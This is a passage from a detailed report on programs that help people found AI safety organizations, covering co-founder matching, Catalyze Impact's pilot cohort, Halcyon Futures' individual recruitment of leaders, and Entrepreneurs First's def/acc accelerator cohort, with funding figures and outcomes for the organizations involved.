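| Lottery | – | 2 | 18 |
| One test, 67% accurate | 73 | 3.7 | 16.3 |
| One test, 80% accurate | 52 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| One test, 90% accurate | 36 | 10 | 10 |
| Two independent tests, each 80% accurate | 20 | 12.8 | 7.2 |

Two mediocre tests can predict a founder's success better than one very good test, but only if they make different mistakes. A second interview much like the first therefore adds little. The low correlation between Charity Entrepreneurship's interviews and its test tasks would be useful if each predicted success, because combining them would then reduce the effect of each one's errors.

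Recruitment matters as much as testing. With a single 80% accurate test, doubling the number of applicants without raising their average quality would still give the program about 6 good founders. If better outreach instead raised the share of good founders among applicants from 10% to 20%, the program would admit 10 good founders, as many as a 90% accurate test would select from the original pool.

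How participants pair up matters too. If 6 of the 20 are good founders and everyone pairs up at random, on average fewer than one pair will contain two good founders, compared with three if the good founders all pair with one another.

### Matching co-founders

Participants can observe one another for weeks, so they learn far more about each other than the selectors knew. Charity Entrepreneurship's *How to Successfully Pick a Co-Founder* describes how participants draft a fundraising plan or a system for measuring results with one person, then do another task with someone else. Switching partners helps them tell whether friction with any one person is normal.

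Short projects may reveal little about how co-founders handle conflict, because most people can be pleasant for a week. Kagel says AIM now tries to prompt more conflict between participants early on, and watches whether they resolve it constructively or split up quickly. About a quarter of AIM's charities close within two years, and Kagel says trouble between co-founders is a common reason when the idea was sound. A program can create useful conflict by giving a pair a real decision with a deadline, such as which half of a budget to cut.

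Charity Entrepreneurship's guide recommends shared values and different skills. It also suggests questionnaires, which bring up subjects that people avoid while they are getting on well. For a safety organization, the questions might include:

- How many years do you expect to stay, and what would make you leave sooner?
- What salary do you need, and how many hours do you want to work?
- Where can you legally live and work?
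- Which of us decides when we disagree about research, hiring or money?
- Would you accept funding from a company that builds advanced AI?
- What result would persuade you to close the organization?

The guide warns against pairing someone who plans to lead a charity for five to ten years with someone who wants to try it for two. Such a partnership is likely to fail even if both founders are excellent.

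Without a deadline for choosing a cofounder, people keep their options open and the best partners wait for each other to choose. Catalyze asked participants to decide near the end of its online phase whether to continue with their partner. Its staff then assessed each pair before the month in London, which let them select a second time with much better evidence.

Entrepreneurs First says 80% of its participants find a co-founder within eight weeks, and credits a full-time, in-person cohort of people who all want to start something immediately. The figure shows that strangers can form teams quickly, but not that the teams last. Participants also have a strong incentive to pair up, since the next stage offers teams up to $250,000 of investment. The share of pairs still working together after a year would be more useful.

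Company founders usually earn their shares over time, which is called vesting. Without vesting, a founder with half the company could leave after a few weeks and keep all of it. Suppose two founders have 50% each, and their shares vest monthly over four years, with nothing for anyone who leaves in the first year. A founder who leaves after six months gets nothing, and one who leaves after 18 months keeps 18/48 of 50%, or about 19% of the company.

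Nonprofits have no shares to divide, so disputes are more likely to be about titles and control. Before they apply for funding, founders should settle who leads each area and who breaks ties, since a funder will ask. Charity Entrepreneurship advises putting these terms in a founders' agreement once both founders are confident in the match.

**Break-ups.** Before their first project, potential cofounders should agree on who may keep the idea, the code and the contacts if they separate. This matters most when one person arrived with a research plan and the other helped improve it. The program should tell participants that ending a trial won't count against either person, or they will hide their doubts until after they raise money.

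**Existing partners.** Incubator Week asks people to bring a partner, with rare exceptions for outstanding solo applicants. BlueDot Impact tells people without a partner to consider past collaborators, colleagues and friends, and offers a matching database. Former colleagues are probably the safest choice. Friends may never have worked together, and the charity guide warns that a conflict could end the friendship.

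### Whether founders need a partner

Most programs assume that two founders are better than one. Howell and Bingham (2019) give the usual reasons in *Solo vs. Co*: co-founders share the work, bring different skills and support each other through setbacks. Most venture capitalists are also reluctant to back a solo founder, so having a co-founder helps with fundraising even if it has no other benefit.

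In *Sole Survivors*, Greenberg and Mollick (2020) found that solo founders often did better than teams. They surveyed people who had raised money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and then set up a formal organization, covering 3,526 ventures. Solo founders had started 28% of the ventures, pairs 31%, and larger teams the rest. After adjusting for experience, industry, money raised and other differences, they found that solo founders had 2.6 times the odds of running an ongoing for-profit business compared with teams of three or more, and their ventures had 54% lower odds of having closed. Solo founders also earned more revenue than pairs and about as much as larger teams. NYU Stern overstates the revenue result in its *Research Highlights* by saying that solo founders earned more than teams in general.

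The result seems to reverse for nonprofits. Solo founders had 42% lower odds than larger teams of running an ongoing nonprofit or artistic venture. This is weak evidence that solo nonprofit founders are more likely to fail, because the comparison covers all 3,526 ventures, including those that were never meant to be nonprofits. It may only show that people working alone start fewer nonprofits.

The study also can't show that a given founder would do better alone, because people chose whether to have partners. Everyone in the sample had already raised money, so it excludes solo founders who couldn't. A one-person business may also survive because it costs so little to run. By contrast, solo founders were at a disadvantage in data from Y Combinator and the company database Crunchbase, though less so if they had broad or deep experience.

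An AI safety program should help most participants find a partner, because few people have both the research judgment and the management skill that many safety organizations need. But it shouldn't require one as a condition of support. Charity Entrepreneurship, which generally recommends two founders, says it is better to start alone and bring someone in later than to settle for a poor match. A program can give a strong solo founder an adviser and money for an early hire, and leave the co-founder position open.

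## Running a cohort for safety founders at Catalyze Impact

Catalyze Impact tested selection and co-founder matching on a full cohort in a pilot that finished in London in early 2025. Eleven organizations took part. Seven still listed a single founder afterwards, although finding a co-founder was a main part of the offer. By late 2026, two of the eleven had merged into a company that is now dormant, a third had ended, and a fourth had changed direction.

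### From independent researchers to organizations

Alexandra Bos, a recent graduate in Amsterdam who had reached the last round of Charity Entrepreneurship's selection, began Catalyze in 2023, originally to help people do AI safety research without an employer. In a call for a co-founder on the EA Forum, Bos proposed that Catalyze help these researchers win grants, find mentors and stay productive, and act as their fiscal sponsor. Bos saw this as another way to expand a field with almost no research jobs. When a commenter pointed to several programs with overlapping services, Bos replied that most of Catalyze's value would come from packaging such services for people who had already finished a program like MATS.

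By that autumn, Catalyze had come to share Hobbhahn's view that independent research was a poor substitute for a job, and wanted to create organizations instead. Bos had two colleagues by then: Kay Kozaronek, who had co-founded a safety research group, and Gábor Szórád, who had led teams of up to 8,200 people. In a request on Manifund, Catalyze Impact proposed a three-month program for up to 20 people, with one month online and two in London.

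| Item | Planned cost |
|---|---|
| Accommodation in London, two months | $149,000 |
| Participants' stipends, three months | $146,000 |
| Salaries for four staff, eight months | $139,000 |
| Office and venues | $41,000 |
| Participants' travel | $24,000 |
| Staff travel and administration | $20,000 |
| Daily lunches in London | $18,000 |
| Guest lecturers | $15,000 |
| 15% buffer | $83,000 |
| Total | $635,000 |

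This comes to almost $32,000 per participant, more than half of which would have gone to participants' housing, stipends, travel and food. The stipend was $2,400 a month, which Catalyze admitted was quite low.

Ryan Kidd of MATS, an unpaid adviser to Catalyze, gave it $15,000 to cover three months. He advised running a small trial first, because there might not be enough senior researchers to lead many new organizations. Catalyze did start small: it ran a one-week product design sprint with a new evaluations organization, advised other founders, and held a dinner and a question-and-answer session for people interested in founding.

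By mid-2024 Catalyze had raised about $130,000, half of the $260,000 it had named as the minimum for a reduced program. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Catalyze Impact* records a grant of $123,000 from October 2023, which probably accounts for most of that sum. Catalyze decided to go ahead with an "adjusted version" and cut the stay in London from two months to one. It had warned that a shorter program would leave founders little time to prepare for fundraising and might put off senior people who needed financial security.

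### How the pilot worked

Applications closed in September 2024, and Catalyze Impact says more than 200 people applied. The eleven organizations named 16 founders in total, equal to at most 8% of the number of applicants.

The online phase ran through November and December. Catalyze Impact intended the joint projects to develop participants' plans for an organization and to test possible partners. The second phase ran throughout January at the offices of the London Initiative for Safe AI, and participants could ask for a stipend and attend office hours with mentors and advisers. Francesca Gomez, who co-founded Wiser Human, said weekly sessions with staff and mentors gave the founders candid feedback they couldn't have gotten otherwise.

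Catalyze also set up two funding networks, one for donors to nonprofits and one for investors in companies. It invited donors who could give at least $15,000 a year and investors who could put in at least $20,000, but neither group had to fund anything. Donors could choose what to fund themselves or leave the decision to an AI safety expert. Catalyze expected to run two rounds a year, each requiring 2 to 10 hours from a member. It scheduled the next round for early February 2025, just after the month in London.

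Each donor round had room for three to six proposals. Eight of the eleven organizations were nonprofits or expected to be, so they couldn't all have pitched in the same round.

At the end of the online phase, 66% of participants said their time in the program had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, and 85% said so at the end of the London phase. The increase may partly reflect who remained in the program, since staff assessed the pairs between the two phases. Participants also estimated that the program had either made their organization possible or saved them 11 months on average.

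### The eleven organizations

After the pilot, Catalyze Impact published a list of the organizations, with their plans and the funding they were seeking. Two worked on AI control, the development of safeguards that should hold even if an AI system tries to get around them. One was a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit.

| Organization | Work | Founders listed | Legal form in early 2025 | Money sought |
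|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | AI control: threat models and tests of safeguards | 2 | Probably nonprofit | $400,000 |
| Luthien | AI control: software for everyday use | 1 | Nonprofit | $500,000 |
| Anchor Research | Tests of agents that run for days or weeks | 1 | Probably nonprofit | $50,000–200,000 |
| Lyra Research | Automating safety research | 1 | Probably nonprofit | $100,000 |
| Jacques Thibodeau's unnamed startup | Automating safety research | 1 | Public benefit corporation | $400,000 |
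| Live Theory | Research methods that adapt to context | 1 | Nonprofit, open to change | $100,000–500,000 |
| Aintelope | Alignment methods based on the brain and social behavior | 2 | Nonprofit | 475,000 (currency not stated) |
| Netholabs | Brain emulation, starting with mice | 3 | Company | Investment, no sum given |
| TamperSec | Secure enclosures for AI hardware | 1 | Company | Up to $1.5 million, plus $500,000 for a separate project |
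| More Light | Protecting insiders who speak out about AI companies | 1 | Nonprofit | About $700,000 |
| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for safety-minded staff at AI companies | 2 | Nonprofit | $264,000 for six months |

Catalyze had advertised for technical research organizations, but the cohort also included other kinds. TamperSec was building a product, More Light offered legal and security help, and AI Leadership Collective planned a training program.

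Some founders arrived with a project already under way. Jonathan Happel had worked full time on TamperSec since September 2024, two months before the program began. Netholabs and Live Theory probably also predated Catalyze. Netholabs was planning its third animal research facility soon after the program ended, and Live Theory had the equivalent of about four full-time people on its projects. Aintelope had a legal entity in Germany, and Anchor had grown out of Diogo Cruz's earlier research.

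Others started with almost nothing. Ronak Mehta, who founded Lyra, hadn't considered automating safety research until a scoring exercise for the Catalyze application led him to the idea. Jai Dhyani, who founded Luthien, said he had no idea at the start how to build a company or a nonprofit. Catalyze says it "incubated" all eleven, but for TamperSec, at least, it acted as an accelerator.

This mix may explain some of the single founders, since someone with a working project needs a partner less. Some matches also failed. Mehta found a co-founder through the program, but they split up in late January, during the London phase. Mehta then teamed up with Thibodeau, who was also listed alone. Luthien also gained a second founder, Scott Wofford, who is listed in *Luthien*, a CoMotion page on a University of Washington website. So at least three of the seven single founders later had a partner.

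One of Catalyze's targets was for three in five pilot participants to find a co-founder they still worked with four months after the pilot ended. Catalyze doesn't appear to have published the result. Mehta and Thibodeau would have counted towards the target, because they worked together until October 2025, but their company was in trouble soon afterwards.

### Coordinal Research

Coordinal Research described itself as a merger of the former Lyra Research and Vectis AI, the latter apparently being Thibodeau's unnamed startup. Mehta and Thibodeau wrote in their funding request that the team had formed during the Catalyze program. They wanted to build a platform where a researcher could request an experiment in plain words and AI agents would write the code, run it and report the results.

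Mehta later wrote about the company on the EA Forum. Both founders had pitched to a funder at the end of the Catalyze program and been turned down. In April 2025, someone at a shared workspace put Mehta back in touch with the funder. Mehta spent three hours writing an email, and the funder then invested $125,000 through a SAFE. Catalyze's own report describes Coordinal as a nonprofit that received $110,000 from members of Catalyze's donor circle. The two accounts may describe different stages, since the founders took a while to choose a company over a nonprofit.

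The money wasn't enough for the plan. More than half went to computing and contractors, leaving at most $62,500, enough to pay two people in the San Francisco Bay Area about $5,200 a month each for six months. Mehta was also spending about $5,000 a month from personal savings while waiting for grant decisions. Mehta now suspects that a grant too small for the work can do more harm than good, because founders keep trying without enough money to succeed.

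Catalyze's donor circle treats $50,000 to $300,000 as enough to launch an organization. The lower end of that range might support one person in a cheap city for a year, but not a technical team with large computing bills.

After the split with Thibodeau, Mehta worked with another partner for about three months and then alone. The research system's average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the evaluation organization METR, rose from 0.55 to 1.62 in a month, for about $30,000 of computing. The app did badly; a friend who tried it couldn't work out the interface. Meanwhile, AI companies were adding similar features to their own coding tools. In April 2026 Coefficient Giving declined a request for $1 million, citing too little research experience, and Mehta put the company into hibernation.

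Mehta blames some of this on trying to do three jobs at once and on showing the work to too few people. Mehta also thinks founders are told to find a partner partly to reassure funders, and regrets not having split up sooner or worked alone from the start. But Mehta burned out within weeks of starting to work alone, so the story is weak evidence for going solo. It does suggest that a program should keep helping after the first pitch. In its 2023 call on the EA Forum, Catalyze planned a third phase of individual coaching and fundraising support, but its 2024 call described only the first two phases.

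Before Coordinal failed, Mehta told Catalyze that it was impossible to imagine the company existing without the program. If that is right, the program had a large counterfactual impact on Coordinal's founding, but the company lasted only about a year.

### Luthien

Luthien raised money faster. Catalyze credited its donor circle with nearly $190,000 in Luthien's first two months. Dhyani listed $150,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, $30,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and individual donations of roughly $5,000 to $20,000 each. He said he had more than a year of runway within three months of the program.

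In early 2026, Dhyani and Wofford moved the work into a public benefit corporation. Luthien gave speed as a main reason: Seldon's second batch accepted only for-profits, grants were slow, and the founders were still waiting for the IRS to decide whether donations were tax-deductible.

Luthien had ended by the summer. *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs*, Dhyani's funding request for his next organization, Separatrix, describes Luthien as his previous project and refers readers to a post-mortem. Separatrix looks for ways to test AI models without deceiving them and studies how to give AI systems reasons to cooperate with people. Dhyani started it with about $30,000 left over from Luthien, and his Manifund account shows about $205,000 in donations to it since then. He has stayed in the field, and says his experience at Luthien motivated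 much of the new research.

### The other eight

AI Leadership Collective seems to have changed direction within a few months. It had planned to train 25 employees of AI companies, but its co-founder Cecilia Callas told Catalyze in 2025 that the team had seed funding for an AI safety communications project. By then, Wiser Human had received $15,000 from the donor circle, less than 4% of what it wanted, and had since applied for larger grants.

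TamperSec was hiring two engineers and a business development lead. The LessWrong user jonathan h advertised the jobs with a deadline of March 16, probably in 2025, since the roles match those on Catalyze's list. That list describes the other five organizations only as of early 2025. Their later status is unclear, but this is not evidence that they closed.

| Organization | Last known status | Source |
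|---|---|---|
| Lyra Research and Thibodeau's startup | Merged as Coordinal in 2025; dormant since spring 2026 | Coordinal Research; EA Forum |
| Luthien | Moved to a for-profit structure in early 2026; ended by summer 2026 | Luthien; Separatrix |
| AI Leadership Collective | Funded for a communications project in 2025; later status unclear | Catalyze Impact |
| Wiser Human | Operating with a little seed funding in 2025; later status unclear | Catalyze Impact |
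| TamperSec | Hiring in early 2025; later status unclear | jonathan h |
| Netholabs, More Light, Live Theory, Anchor Research, Aintelope | Seeking money in early 2025; later status unclear | Catalyze Impact |

The seed money Catalyze reported for Luthien, Wiser Human and Coordinal totals about $315,000. The four organizations behind those names had asked for $1.4 million.

### From a cohort to one-to-one support

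In the fall of 2025, Catalyze planned to run several programs a year starting in 2026, each aimed at a particular gap in the field. It does not appear to have announced a cohort for 2026. By March it was instead offering founders "highly customized" individual support, according to the copy of its program page on Longterm Wiki. Staff help each founder choose a problem, introduce them to possible co-founders and funders, and pay them a stipend. Founders can also join office hours with people such as Jaime Sevilla, director of the research institute Epoch AI, and Goodfire's Eric Ho.

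Catalyze's reasons for the change are unclear, but individual support has some advantages. It can begin whenever a founder is ready, suits people at different stages, and doesn't require housing 20 people in London.

The main drawback of individual support is in matching co-founders. Each member of a cohort of 20 can choose among 19 possible partners, all free at the same time, while a founder who gets individual support can choose only among people the staff know. Catalyze warned in 2023 that taking 16 people instead of 20 would probably reduce the share who found a co-founder. Others still see a need for cohorts. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) described recruiting 30 people for a two-week co-founding program in San Francisco this December.

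Catalyze's total of about 15 organizations includes the pilot's eleven, so it has added about four since then. Its page said that most of the 15 had raised six or seven figures, which means at least eight had raised $100,000 or more. Luthien and Coordinal are the only two from the pilot known to have raised that much, and neither is still operating. In 2023 Catalyze aimed for at least 30% of its organizations to raise more than $1 million each within a year, or four of the pilot's eleven. "Six or seven figures" covers anything from $100,000 to almost $10 million, so it doesn't show whether Catalyze met that target.

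## Recruiting established leaders one at a time

Catalyze began supporting people individually after running a cohort. Halcyon Futures has done so since Mike McCormick founded it in 2023. It looks for people who have already founded a large company, run a big team, or held a senior post in government or academia. It helps each person choose a problem, sometimes pays for their first months, and introduces them to larger funders.

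### How Halcyon works

McCormick was a partner at GPV, a venture capital firm, until 2022. In The Delphi Podcast's *Mike McCormick*, an interview from around October 2025, he explains that he wanted to do things a venture fund can't, such as paying for policy work and nonprofits, and that he was tired of convincing an investment committee. He made grants for a while before founding Halcyon as a nonprofit.

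McCormick's reasons for recruiting leaders individually are mostly social. A 40-year-old who has run a large company goes to an AI safety conference, finds a room full of 23-year-olds, and drifts away. He thinks successful people rarely make an unusual career move until they see people they respect do the same, so Halcyon holds retreats and introduces them to each other. Most of the people it has worked with got no grant, because many were already well off or could change jobs quickly. Granted AI puts the number it has advised on career changes at more than 100.

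Halcyon's finances fit this account. Grantable's *Halcyon Futures Inc* records three grants in 2024, totaling $185,000 and averaging about $62,000. The count may leave out grants to individuals, which American charities report separately. Halcyon had $2.1 million in revenue that year and paid its two full-time officers $437,000, more than twice the total of the recorded grants.

McCormick added a venture fund in 2025. He raises money for it from investors who hope for a return, and he alone chooses its investments, though he consults advisers, including senior staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Halcyon sets the size of each grant and investment case by case. A quarter to a third of the fund's investments are in founders the nonprofit helped first. McCormick has often known those founders for more than a year before investing, whereas startups with competing offers sometimes give him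 48 hours to decide.

Halcyon has a conflict of interest because it runs both a nonprofit and a fund. It wants to be the first investor in any company started by the founders it supports, so the fund may profit when someone the nonprofit is advising chooses to start a company instead of a charity. McCormick says he doesn't care which they choose, and Halcyon has helped launch both. A founder facing that choice should still get a second opinion from someone who doesn't run a fund.

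McCormick wants founders with an unusual advantage in solving their chosen problem. Several people asked him to back data centers secure enough to withstand foreign governments, and he preferred veterans of US intelligence to a 25-year-old former product manager at Google. He also looks for costly choices, such as leaving a well-paid career, because good founders can fake enthusiasm. This test is weaker when Halcyon's grant covers part of the cost.

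He admits that he often relies on "the vibe". One founder put him off by insisting every week for six weeks that the funding round would close the next week. The trained judges in Nigeria had a poor record, which is a reason to distrust impressions from a few meetings, but knowing someone for a year should reveal much more.

### Goodfire from first meeting to operation

Eric Ho was running RippleMatch, a recruiting company, when he began to worry about where AI was heading. He didn't know whether to start a company, start a nonprofit, or just spend a few months thinking. Halcyon offered grants to Ho and to Dan Balsam, RippleMatch's head of AI, and asked whether Ho would quit if he had that support. Ho talked to his board and left. Halcyon then held a retreat where the pair met leading AI researchers, and they came across the idea of working on interpretability.

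They still needed a scientist. Tom McGrath, who had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team, left Google in March 2024 for South Park Commons, a community for technologists deciding what to work on next. According to Contrary Research, he connected with Ho and Balsam after writing a document that matched many of their beliefs. South Park Commons' *Goodfire* presents the company as one of its own, so at least two organizations take some credit for the launch.

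Goodfire raised $7 million in its seed round in 2024, some of it from Halcyon. Menlo Ventures then led a $50 million round, in which Anthropic made its first direct investment in another company. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Later that month, Goodfire published a method for recording the internal activity of a trillion-parameter model.

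Ho could probably have raised money without Halcyon. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* notes that his previous company had passed $10 million in annual recurring revenue. Halcyon probably contributed most by getting him and Balsam to leave their jobs sooner and pointing them toward AI safety research. But McGrath had left Google intending to start an interpretability company, and might have found other partners. Without Halcyon, a similar company might have existed with less experienced management, while Ho built something else.

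### Which organizations raised the money

In the 2025 interview, McCormick counted 16 new organizations that had raised about $250 million. His Founder Lodge profile now lists more than 20 organizations and over $300 million in later funding, and Granted AI's listing gives the funding as over $350 million. Halcyon doesn't appear to have published a breakdown, but some of the organizations have announced what they raised.

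| Organization | Work | Halcyon's part | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Interpretability | Grants to two founders, retreat, seed investment | $207 million in three rounds |
| Fathom | Nonprofit that gathers public views on AI | In Granted AI's list | $25 million at launch in 2024 |
| AI Underwriting Company | Insurance and safety standards for AI agents | Grant to the founder, then investment | Amount unclear; backers include Nat Friedman and Emergence |
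| Transluce | Nonprofit AI research | Donor | Amount unclear; Schmidt Sciences also gave |
| Asymmetric Security | Cybersecurity | Investor | $4.2 million in January 2026 |
| Unnamed company | Highly secure data centers | Investor | Not public |
| Andon Labs, Archia | AI safety or security | In Granted AI's list | Unclear |

Some of these may not be among the 20. Granted AI describes its list as companies in Halcyon's venture fund, but Fathom (2024) and Transluce's *Our Purpose* show that two of them are funded by donations. The Network Search's *Mike Mccormick* names other investments, including Gray Swan, Haize Labs and Lucid Computing, some of which predate the fund. Buying shares in a company contributes much less than helping someone start it.

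Goodfire had raised $57 million by the time of the interview, or 23% of the $250 million. If McCormick counted Fathom's launch money, that would be another 10%, leaving about $168 million for the other 14 organizations. That is an average of $12 million each, though a few may have most of it.

Adding Goodfire's latest round of $150 million to the earlier total gives $400 million, of which Goodfire would have raised more than half. The two newer totals are well below $400 million, so they probably predate that round. Anyone using money raised as a measure of success should therefore ask Halcyon for the total without Goodfire.

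### Other programs that support founders individually

The Constellation Incubator used to let founders join whenever they were ready, as Halcyon does. It admitted people for four months, including those who didn't yet have an idea, and expected them in the office two days a week. The Founders Residency that replaced it takes a small cohort on fixed dates. Each team still gets some individual support, through regular meetings with a "Residency Partner" from the staff and a review around the fourth month. But Constellation doesn't require founders to have run anything before. It gives each team desks among more than 25 other safety organizations, where they can find advisers and first hires.

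According to *Founder Toolkit*, the Future of Life Foundation is also an incubator and helps start organizations that steer powerful technology toward benefiting life and away from large-scale harm. It is unclear whether the foundation recruits leaders individually or what it offers them.

Founder-in-residence posts also support one leader at a time. Coefficient Giving's Navigators Incubator is the closest current program to what the Existential Security Team suggested in 2023, but no well-documented AI safety organization seems to have begun this way yet. A one-year post at a salary of $150,000 costs more than twice Halcyon's average grant in 2024. If one resident in three launches an organization, salaries alone come to $450,000 per organization. That may be worth paying for someone who has to learn an unfamiliar field first and can't afford to do it unpaid.

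In September 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a job at Kairos, which runs research training and supports university groups. The job is to build an incubator, Kairos Labs, with two years of funding, at a salary of $140,000 to $270,000. Kairos has $50 million from Coefficient Giving for those two years, but the money covers all its programs. Kairos Labs is due to start in early 2027. Its new head will design the selection process and format, so it could still be run as a cohort.

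Kairos Labs and Halcyon look for nearly opposite kinds of founders. Kairos wants people who already know AI safety well and are committed to it to start non-technical projects, which it thinks existing incubators neglect. Halcyon recruits successful people from outside the field. Both could be right about different kinds of organization. The Existential Security Team found that experienced entrepreneurs from outside were a poor fit for its ideas, most of which involved no product, whereas Halcyon's two best-documented launches, Goodfire and the AI Underwriting Company, both sell something.

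Kairos may struggle to do all this at once. It grew from three people to 12 in 2026 while taking on several new programs, and one commenter on its announcement worried that it was trying to do too much.

### Comparison with cohorts

Individual recruitment probably costs more per organization. Halcyon's 16 organizations in about two years come to eight a year, or roughly $260,000 each if it spent all its 2024 revenue. Catalyze originally budgeted almost $32,000 per participant, or about $64,000 per pair of founders. The comparison is rough, because Halcyon's revenue also paid for advice to people who founded nothing, and some of Catalyze's pairs would have failed to launch. A cohort also gets cheaper per person as it grows, since 20 people can attend the same workshop, while McCormick needs about as many dinners and phone calls for the twentieth executive as for the first.

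Recruiting leaders individually costs more but brings in more senior founders. A chief executive may need months to hand over a company, and individual support can start before they resign. Senior founders also tend to have contacts and management experience already.

The approach depends heavily on personal connections, and Halcyon had only about three staff in 2025. Its one clearly open route is its stream in the MATS fellowship. MATS asks for technical skill and a rough idea from applicants who want to build products, and then lets them choose their own project. Fellows with at least five years' experience in recruiting or operations can instead search Halcyon's database of thousands of contacts for people to match with its companies. This should help Halcyon use its network better, but it won't find people outside that network.

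Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* tries to reach a wider pool of founders by combining a public call with talent scouts, direct outreach, and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. It is looking for "philanthropic founders", who care more about solving a large problem than about profit. Scouts will reach people the funder's staff have never met, but they will probably also favor people like themselves. The public call is therefore worth keeping even if most of the strongest candidates come through referrals.

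An open cohort's help is more likely to be decisive than Halcyon's, because someone without savings or contacts may be unable to start without a stipend. When the interviewer asked McCormick why his founders didn't just raise $20 million from investors, he replied that some of them do. Such founders would often have started something anyway, so Halcyon adds most when they would otherwise have built an ordinary software company, and least when they were already moving into AI safety.

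A recruiter could find out which case applies by asking each person, at the first meeting, to write down what they expect to do without help over the next two years. The recruiter could also use the answers to decide how much time to spend on each person. An executive who has a safety project and willing investors may need only a few introductions, so a year's attention is better spent on one who is worried about AI but about to accept another job.

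## Using startup accelerators to build defensive technology

Startup accelerators try to produce more safety companies like Goodfire. They usually take shares, which are worth something only if the company grows, so they mostly back work that someone will pay for. Several justify this with the idea of defensive acceleration.

### What counts as defensive

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out the idea in a 2023 essay on techno-optimism. He argued that some technologies make the world better much more reliably than others, and that some can limit the harm others do. He also argued that people have to choose directions deliberately, because the world invests too much in some and too little in others. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls this approach "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", where "differential" means that defenses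 should improve faster than threats.

Matt Clifford of Entrepreneurs First used the name def/acc in May 2024, leaving out "decentralized and democratic". He writes that governments can "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating a dangerous technology, or people can "strengthen the shield" by building better defenses, which he calls "close to a free lunch". His examples of defenses include pandemic detection, vaccine development, cyber defense and missile defense. For AI, he asks what governments will need to defend against terrorists with much stronger hacking tools, and what would make a world with billions of capable AI agents go well.

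Because of the missing words, a surveillance system that catches terrorists could qualify under Clifford's definition, but it fits badly with Buterin's if it gives one government much more power over everyone else.

Defensive technology can create risks of its own, as missile defense shows. A country with a reliable shield may feel safer striking first, and its rivals may respond by building more missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses by treaty in 1972 partly for this reason.

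Most of the hard cases are tools that work equally well for attackers and defenders. For example, a red-teaming toolkit attacks an AI system to find its weaknesses, and anyone can run it.

| Technology | Defensive use | Possible use by attackers | What would favor defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming toolkit | Developers fix weaknesses before release | Finding the same weaknesses first | Early access for developers; checks on customers |
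| Detector of AI-generated voices | Banks catch fraud | Practicing until a fake passes | Limits on how often unknown users can test |
| Software that coordinates robots against drones | Stopping an attack | Coordinating an attack | Export controls and contracts, more than design |
| Faster vaccine development | Ending an outbreak sooner | Learning how to alter a virus | Screening users; withholding some data |
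| Tamper-resistant enclosures for AI chips | Protecting the model and showing that nobody has interfered | Few obvious ones | Little needed |

In *Securing the Interface*, Moulange praises Clifford's case but thinks it doesn't explain what governments and funders should do. Moulange proposes that they first choose strategically important areas and identify technologies there that probably favor defense. They should then develop some of those technologies sooner or further than the ones that favor attackers or neither side. Finally, they should plan in advance how to get the results to defenders, and carry out the plan once the technology exists.

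A tool that finds software flaws is defensive if the software's owners use it first and have time to make repairs. Giving them this head start is the hardest step for a startup, because selling to anyone who can pay eliminates it and vetting every customer slows growth. An accelerator can ask founders about this tradeoff before it invests, when they have no revenue to lose.

Military "defense" is also different from def/acc. For example, Helicon makes carbon-fiber frames for drones, which can carry cameras, parcels or bombs. Entrepreneurs First presented Helicon at its April 2026 demo day, where startups pitch to investors, and the company had by then signed letters of intent worth $18.5 million.

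### The def/acc cohort at Entrepreneurs First

Clifford had led negotiations for Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and wanted to do something useful in the private sector. He ran the def/acc cohort himself, which people could join until September 2, 2024. The cohort kept the firm's usual format, in which participants receive a stipend and in return give the firm an option to invest after 12 weeks.

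Clifford made three changes. He advised every team the firm funded, and he recruited speakers and advisers such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Kate Bingham, the former chair of Britain's Vaccine Taskforce. He considered a very small number of teams that were already building something, and offered them the investment at the start. Microsoft added up to $350,000 in computing credits for startups in the cohort. That could exceed the firm's investment of $250,000, although startups can't use credits to pay salaries.

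Half of the $250,000 bought 8% of the company, which implies a valuation of about $1.56 million. The other half was an "MFN" (most favored nation) SAFE. This kind of SAFE has no valuation cap of its own, but the investor can take the best terms that the company offers on a later one. Suppose a startup then raises $500,000 from someone else on a SAFE with a post-money cap of $5 million:

- The new investor's SAFE converts into 10% of the company.
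- Entrepreneurs First adopts the same cap, so its $125,000 SAFE converts into 2.5%.
- Existing shareholders keep the remaining 87.5%, so the firm's original 8% shrinks to 7%.

Entrepreneurs First would own 9.5% in total and the founders 80.5%, before any new investors bought shares in a priced round.

The firm doesn't appear to have published a list of the companies that came out of the cohort. TamperSec, which acknowledges the program's support, is the most likely candidate, because its founder began working on it full time in the month the cohort started. Catalyze Impact also claims TamperSec, so anyone adding up both programs' results could easily count it twice.

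At least three companies at the April 2025 demo day also fit the theme and the timing. According to Entrepreneurs First, HelmGuard AI, a cybersecurity company, had pilots at financial firms and four late-stage deals worth more than $100,000. Parakeet Security, which protects voice AI, had six pilots and possible deals worth $250,000. Mutable Tactics, which makes software for teams of military robots, had beaten 75 teams to win a Danish-Ukrainian counter-drone competition. But the firm's list doesn't connect any of the three to def/acc, and the same demo day included AI companions for children and a tool for making video ads. Pilots and possible deals are also much weaker evidence than revenue.

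It is unclear how these companies, or TamperSec, were doing in late 2026.

The cohort was probably a one-off. In its announcement, Microsoft invited people to register for "future cohorts", but Clifford describes def/acc on his website as a program he ran in 2024. He now leads international affairs at Anthropic and remains at Entrepreneurs First only as non-executive chair. The program depended so heavily on his time and contacts that it would have been hard to repeat without him.

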